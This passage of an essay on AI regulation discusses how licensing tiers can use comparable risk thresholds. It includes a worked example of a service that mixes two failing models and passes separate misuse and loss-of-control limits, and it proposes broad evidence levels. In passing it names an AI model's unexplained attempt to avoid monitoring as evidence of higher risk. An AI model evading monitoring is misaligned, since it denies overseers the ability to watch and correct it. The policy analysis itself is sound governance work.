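The contradictions in the customer-service law are easy to see because both thresholds are probabilities of the same danger. Most drafts have thresholds that can't be compared. In the MIRI draft, for example, nobody can tell whether "worrisome" behaviour is a higher or lower threshold than the inspectors' unstated reasons for refusing a run. Drafters could compare the thresholds if every tier used the same scale.

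According to Scholefield and colleagues, Cass-Beggs and others suggest that only an international joint laboratory should develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and that nobody should develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. Because both limits are on the same scale, no model can fall under two rules at once. But the levels are qualitative, so officials could still disagree about how to classify a model.

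A single scale may also be easier to enforce. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines schemes that put the burden of proof on providers because they know more about their models than regulators do. The goal is rules under which compliant providers choose to apply and others stay away. The paper proves that this is possible only when, roughly, any mixture of two failing models also fails.

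Suppose a law sets separate limits of 2 per cent for the risk of misuse and 2 per cent for the risk of losing control. One model has a 3 per cent risk of misuse and none of losing control, and another has the reverse, so both fail. A service that sends half its customers to each model has a 1.5 per cent risk of each kind and passes. With a single limit of 2 per cent on the two risks added together, both models and the service fail at 3 per cent. But a single limit requires someone to decide how to add up two different harms, and a regulator who cares much more about losing control than about misuse won't want to count them equally.

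Precise numbers would also give a false impression of accuracy, since no existing test can reliably distinguish a model at 8 per cent from one at 20. A legislature could instead use four or five broad levels and describe the evidence that belongs in each. An unexplained attempt to avoid monitoring, for example, could move a model up one level. Each tier's rule would then refer to a level. Officials would still argue about borderline cases, and developers would still try to stay just below a boundary, but drafters could easily see whether the rules might let a model keep its licence at a level where a new applicant would be refused one.
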